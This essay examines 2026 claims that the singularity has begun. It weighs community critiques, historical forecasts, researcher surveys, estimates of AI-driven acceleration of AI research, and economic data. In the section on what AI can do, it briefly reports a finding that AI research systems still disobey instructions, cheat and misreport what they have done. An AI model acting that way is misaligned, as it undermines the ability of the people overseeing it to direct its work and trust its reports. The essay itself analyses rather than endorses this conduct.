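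They found that these activities reinforce one another. In the example that opens the study, a computer science student joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Members who follow such a path take the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. Bankman-Fried's fund closed when his company, FTX, went bankrupt in 2022, but the community continued to grow.

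Not everyone who takes part shares the beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that some professors accepted grants to free themselves from teaching, without asking what the funder wanted. Others, she said, didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. She also saw forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. The philosopher Molly Crockett had asked her whether the community had a culture of disclosure like the one for research funded by the tobacco industry.

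Asking for disclosure would be reasonable. Much of the rest is ordinary, and Brennan objects that all social movements raise money, recruit and seek influence. Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth without comparing it with others, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, AI ethics or economics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests one real difference, that people worried about existential risk built much of their intellectual world outside universities. They avoided some of academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

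Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They found that claims to scientific and technical expertise were central to how effective altruists justified their giving in all three areas.

The network matters most for judging forecasts. Readers often treat agreement among many experts as strong evidence, but experts who read the same forums may make the same mistakes. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

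n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.2, that comes to about five. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI safety, and the same discount applies to sceptics who share a department.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They found that the share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 a year to about 1,300. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it a central subject.

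The growth is striking, but the figure on race partly reflects how they sorted the papers. Each paper could belong to only one class, and their definition of AI ethics included research on discrimination, so a paper about racial harm would usually count as ethics. Their criticism of the companies is easier to check. Most safety frameworks published by leading developers have thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for discrimination.

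### Beliefs that serve company interests

O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence spreads because it is useful to the people who sell AI. An executive who warns that AI could end the world is also presenting his own company as the one to trust with it. Forecasters have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. O'Sullivan notes that this interval is convenient because it is short enough to justify huge investment today and long enough that nobody has to answer for the forecast.

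O'Sullivan's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over doubts about his honesty. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman came back, while three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that OpenAI was always about profit rather than saving humanity.

The episode shows that the board couldn't enforce its authority against employees and a major investor, but it doesn't show what the founders believed. A belief that later becomes profitable can still have been sincere at the start. Yudkowsky was planning a superintelligence when his institute had almost no money, and Amodei was excited about the Singularity long before it could make him rich.

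O'Sullivan's account is also hard to test, because it fits equally well whether a company races ahead or asks for regulation. Actions that set a company back are better evidence of its motives than speeches. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors after pausing its most capable models in September 2026, and a company that cared about safety only as advertising would be unlikely to make that choice.

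Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, agrees that the beliefs are profitable but is more worried that powerful people hold them sincerely. When SpaceX went public in June 2026, a major part of its pitch was that the industry is on the verge of AGI or superintelligence. In September investors still valued the company at more than $2 trillion. Maréchal calls the belief system a "cult of AI" and draws on the TESCREAL thesis to explain it.

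She is right that officials in Washington and Brussels treat it as settled that AI will transform everything and that people can only adapt, but find hopes of merging with machines too odd to discuss. They have therefore adopted some of the movement's conclusions without examining where they came from. She is less fair in describing superintelligence as "omniscient and omnipotent", because most alignment researchers' concerns assume only a system much better than people at planning and research.

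*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how companies and investors turn an uncertain future into a moral duty. OpenAI presents its work as a way to empower humanity while managing "massive risks", and Andreessen counts the deaths he says delay would cause. Both arguments justify spending money now by pointing to future benefits that nobody can check.

O'Sullivan's own proposals include giving workers a say over the software that manages them, public ownership of some computing power, and making developers demonstrate safety before release. He says that none of this depends on whether superintelligence arrives. By the same reasoning, his criticism doesn't show whether it will. Two worlds could have identical histories up to December 2026, including the same bestsellers, grants and share sales, yet engineers could build a superintelligence in 2030 in one and run into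 an obstacle that takes a century to remove in the other. Geraci, Torres and Ahmed could have written the same studies in both worlds, so their work doesn't show whether superintelligence will arrive either.

Fisher and Severini think technical experts can't settle the debate alone. In their view, people disagree mainly about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and what path its development follows, and knowing how a neural network works doesn't answer any of these questions. Their argument is persuasive for forecasts that look a century ahead, but less so for forecasts of a few years, which people can check against what AI systems have done.

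## The claims about timing and impact set against events to December 2026

Singularitarians and sceptics have been naming dates since the 1960s, and some of those dates have now passed.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 and 1965 | A first machine in 1978, then "more probable than not" by 2000 | Both dates passed without one |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
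| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Superintelligence by 2010 with enough effort; AI by 2020 at the current rate | Both dates passed without one |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029; the Singularity comes in 2045 | Models have passed short versions of the test; 2045 is still open |
| Hofstadter, 2008 | No singularity for a couple of centuries | Too early to judge |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI probably after 2040 and before 2100 | Too early to judge |
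| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | No singularity by 2045 | Too early to judge |
| Walsh, 2016 | Superhuman AI between about 2046 and 2056 | Too early to judge |

The table makes late forecasts look better, because a forecast of 2100 can fail before then only if superhuman intelligence arrives early, while a forecast of 2010 fails once that year is over. Vinge's forecast is the hardest to judge. If he had thought every year from 2005 to 2030 equally likely, he would have given about an 85% chance of superhuman intelligence by December 2026, so its absence is weak evidence against his forecast.

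Kurzweil's prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 has held up well. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and with GPT-4.5, which they had told to play a character, and the judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor requires two-hour interviews, which is much harder, but 2029 no longer looks rash. Assessors judged most of his predictions for 2009 and 2019 wrong, so this one success is little reason to trust his prediction of a singularity in 2045.

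### What AI can and can't do

Progress in mathematics has been faster than almost anyone expected. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that in October OpenAI released 722 papers, written by an unreleased model, that addressed more than 370 open problems. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. These results make it very hard to believe Penrose's claim that mathematicians have an ability no computer can match.

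AI has also become much better at AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks lasting seconds. They add that the systems still disobey instructions, cheat and misreport what they have done.

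AI does less well at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two strongest on its own capabilities index, tasks from its staff's real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard the group expects of an employee. So a machine can be far ahead of people in one field and behind a competent office worker in another, which makes it hard to say when AI reaches "human level". Kelly was right to expect uneven improvement, though recent progress has hardly been steady.

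### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest surveys of AI researchers. They asked some people who had published at leading conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others a similar question about every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, and assumed that science would continue without major disruption. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

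| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next round, which followed the release of ChatGPT. The gap between the two columns is a bigger problem. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet in 2023 the wording changed the answer by 69 years. People who give such different answers to nearly the same question probably don't have a firm view on either. Only 15% to 21% of the researchers invited to each round replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

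Grace and colleagues also asked about particular achievements. In 2023 the typical respondent thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of seven that includes the Riemann hypothesis. AI solved such a problem three years later. The same group gave 17 years for wiring a new house, and that forecast may prove accurate. The mathematical forecast is one of 39, and people tend to remember striking misses. Still, these respondents knew the field well, and their estimate was more than two decades too long for something many of them would have called a mark of genius.

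### Forecasts from late 2026

Recent forecasts by people who build or study AI are much earlier. In November, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg provisionally estimated a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). Legg has been unusually consistent. In 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was keeping his mean estimate for human-level AI at 2028, the same as in earlier years.

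In October Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two or three years and said he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026). He defines AGI more strictly than Legg does, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His suggested test, which most humans would fail, is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

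The AI Futures Project goes further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. Three months earlier, the most bullish of the forecasters had given an even chance of reaching it before 2029. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also shortened his timeline. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, whereas earlier in the year he thought it was most of a decade away.

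These forecasters talk to one another and react to the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. On METR's tasks, the horizon has been doubling every four to seven months.

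The writer Ramez Naam argues that such trends mislead people about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, he finds that the inferred horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's real ones and 41 times longer than Google's.

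A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real work improved as fast as the benchmarks do, it would be 20 to 35 months behind them. That would move a forecast from 2027 to 2029 or 2030, still earlier than almost every sceptic expected. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period to extrapolate from in either direction, but if the gap keeps growing through 2027, he will have shown that the benchmarks were measuring the wrong thing.

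### How much of AI research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much AI was contributing to building new AI. The company had its own models rate its research and development work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. By that rating, its model Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, meaning it completed that work with only high-level human supervision.

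Anthropic says Claude leads a quarter of the work of building its next AI models, up from about 1% in March, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

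Anthropic was grading its product with its product, so the level may be too high. A lenient grader would have had to become much more lenient in five months to produce the whole rise, however. The greater difficulty is that a share of the work is not a measure of speed. If 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

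Claude's help with the other tasks could raise this, and waiting for experiments could lower it. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses how much gains in staff speed might exceed gains in overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the gain in staff productivity it was seeing. The Redwood writer thought staff working about five times faster would be enough.

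To measure the speed of AI progress, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports their conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

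METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures forecasters were surprised that this was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario of a very fast takeoff.

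The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so outsiders can't check how they reached their conclusion.

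A single speed-up is also not an explosion. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. AI was leading almost none of the research at the time. Epoch links the change to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method can therefore nearly double the pace once without any feedback loop. Thorstad's argument that good ideas become harder to find would be seriously weakened if the pace doubled again, and then again more quickly, as AI took over more of the work. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so such evidence could come soon.

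### Whether the returns are large enough

Economists describe the strength of the loop with the returns to research effort, r, which is the ratio m/b in Google DeepMind's model. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1.

Ignoring duplicated work, each doubling of AI efficiency takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Suppose AI has taken over all the research and its efficiency first doubles in three months. The table shows what follows for four published estimates of r.

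| Returns to research effort | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (computer chess, Erdil and colleagues) | 15% longer | Never |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | 4% shorter | 5 years |
| 1.2 (low estimate cited by Chan and colleagues) | 11% shorter | 2 years |
| 1.9 (high estimate cited by Chan and colleagues) | 28% shorter | 10 months |

The estimates of 1.2 and 1.9 come from work by Ho and Whitfill on three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with returns at that level and no other obstacle, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They also list obstacles: experiments need computing power, some kinds of training data are running out, a few tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more however capable the researchers are.

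Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thinks a single number obscures the important difference between *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the amount of research it gets out of each unit of computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the two because treating all research effort as interchangeable implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

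An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, companies have ever more AI researchers waiting for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, AI can attempt everything, but a fixed number of chips has to cover all of it. The slower of the two decides the outcome:

r = min(efficiency returns, capability returns)

Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). He then ran many simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random each time, and 49% produced an explosion. That share rose from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

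The result is close to even odds, but it leaves out one of the best reasons for doubt, a possible shortage of computing power for experiments or training. Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, so his model can't show whether such a shortage would stop an explosion. A more technical worry is that some improvements in algorithms work well only in very large training runs. If so, past gains may have depended on the growing supply of chips, and future gains would shrink if the supply stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but thinks the effect is small, given his guess about how companies measure their progress. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

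Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but are probably approaching it. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In 1998 Hanson complained that Vinge expected an explosion without an analysis to support it. Several analyses now exist, with estimates both above and below the level needed for an explosion.

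### Output, new businesses and institutions

AI has changed the economy much less than it has changed mathematics. In November, Jason Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large investment boom because most of the money pays for imports. Adding the effect of rising share prices brings the total to about 0.6%, roughly what the economy normally gains in a quarter. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

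Furman's figures are far below the 19% annual growth of Christiano's "slow" takeoff. But they mostly measure what companies spend on AI and what shareholders have gained from it, and a useful machine may take years to affect productivity figures. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has long argued that new technologies follow a J-curve, in which firms first spend money reorganising and only later benefit. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that Brynjolfsson thinks the benefits have started, because American productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025. Productivity figures vary a lot from year to year, though, and Furman gave his cautious assessment nine months later.

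The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), estimated that the main AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to investment in 2025 and found that the firms' demand for parts was already pushing up the prices of consumer electronics.

Kahn reports that from January 2026 the number of companies incorporating through the payments company Stripe more than doubled and new sign-ups rose 50% from a year earlier, the largest jump the company had seen. The median new customer of 2026 was earning 50% more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. The rise in median earnings is the most impressive of these figures, because an influx of hobby businesses would normally pull the median down.

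Stripe's customers are only part of the economy, mostly businesses that sell online, and Stripe may also have been winning customers from its rivals. If firms like these produced 1% of American output and all of them grew by half, total output would rise by only 0.5%, so Stripe and Furman can both be right. Kahn cites an analysis of census data that found 20% more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger companies stayed almost flat.

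Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this kind of delay to continue. They chart how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second, because they assume superintelligence will overcome the obstacles. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think slowing the technology is the main way to keep people safe. Defenders of existing professions and rules do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want people to take both seriously, and have founded a research organisation to study the obstacles.

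Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. If a drug takes twelve years to reach patients and spends eight of them in trials, instant discovery would still leave an eight-year wait. Sanders reports that a new trial of rentosertib, a drug created with generative AI, gave its first dose in September 2026 and is due to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as fixed, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

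This position develops the one in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. It is harder to mistake for a denial that AI matters, because they now expect abilities to keep improving quickly and take self-improving AI seriously enough to test for it. When they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. An automated system described by Chan and colleagues did produce a paper that passed peer review, but at a workshop, where standards are usually lower.

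Their view would gain support if models became far more capable over the next five years while American growth stayed at 2% or 3% and new drugs took as long as ever. It would lose support if hospitals, builders and courts changed as quickly as programmers have, without major reforms first. Stripe's figures already count slightly against it, because a person who starts a company with AI agents has no old organisation to change, and new firms may replace the slow ones. But a new firm still needs customers, licences and a bank.

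The opposing view, that superintelligence will overwhelm every obstacle, is harder to test because superintelligence doesn't exist yet. Growth well above anything in American history would support it. Slow growth would count against a claim that present systems are transforming the economy, but a believer can always say that superintelligence is still to come.

Altman has made the test even harder to apply. In his December interview he said that AI would be so "massively deflationary" that measured output might fall while people's lives improved enormously. This is possible, since a free medical answer adds nothing to measured output. But if output wouldn't reflect the improvement, he needs to name a measure that would, such as life expectancy or the hours people have to work.

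### The claims that the singularity has begun

In 2026, several of the best-known people in technology said that the singularity had begun or was near, but they did not all mean the same thing by it.

| Speaker | Statement | Sense of the word | Whether events meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, January | "we have entered the singularity" | Accelerating change | Yes, in the core sense |
| Sam Altman, July | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Intelligence explosion | The loop exists, but nobody has shown that it runs away |
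| Patrick and John Collison of Stripe, August | The world entered it on 1 January | Accelerating change, in business | Yes for their customers, not for the economy |
| Jack Clark, October | It began in 2026 | Science moving too fast for people to follow | In parts of mathematics |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | Humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" | The approach to AGI | Plausible, and it places the event in the future |

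Musk was replying on X to David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had written that he had finished more coding projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Such a sudden gain counts as accelerating change in Yudkowsky's core sense, which requires only that technology speed up further technology. That requirement is easy to meet, and people could have said the same of the personal computer.

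The Collisons admitted in their letter to investors that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". They chose 1 January because their figures began to jump then. A jump is a change of level, and showing that growth itself keeps accelerating would take several years of data. Events this year have weakened the case for the strong form of accelerating change, which holds that progress follows smooth and predictable curves. The speed-up at Anthropic surprised even forecasters who expected a very fast takeoff.

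Clark's claim, made to the International Monetary Fund, is the closest to Vinge's. Kahn reports that Clark defined the singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. Mathematicians are in roughly that position, since they may need months or years to work through the papers OpenAI released in one month. But they expect to understand the proofs eventually, so their situation is nearer to the weaker claim Vinge settled for in 1998, that progress would become harder to understand. Biologists still have to wait for their experiments. Vinge also tied the singularity to minds greater than human ones, which Clark's definition leaves out.

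Clark's views also show how much depends on the definition. A month before his speech, he had put his name to the paper by Chan and colleagues, which says that AI research has not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion. He can hold both views because, even without an intelligence explosion, science can advance faster than people can follow it. A finance minister who heard only the speech could easily have missed the distinction.

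Altman's statement is the most ambitious. Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity' era*, takes him to mean the feedback loop in which AI tools help people write software, do research and build the next AI. That loop exists, and the core claim about an intelligence explosion requires nothing more. The best estimates of r are too uncertain to support the strong claim that the loop produces runaway progress.

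By December Altman was saying "on the eve of the singularity", although AI had become more capable since July. In that interview he mostly used the word in the horizon sense. He said that people struggle to form good intuitions about models much more intelligent than they are, and that he couldn't confidently predict 2029. He then predicted nanobots, space elevators and an end to the common cold, so he evidently doesn't accept the strong claim that nobody can foresee anything. He also described the decision to "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as still ahead. If so, the runaway stage had not begun in July, and "eve" is the more accurate of his two descriptions.
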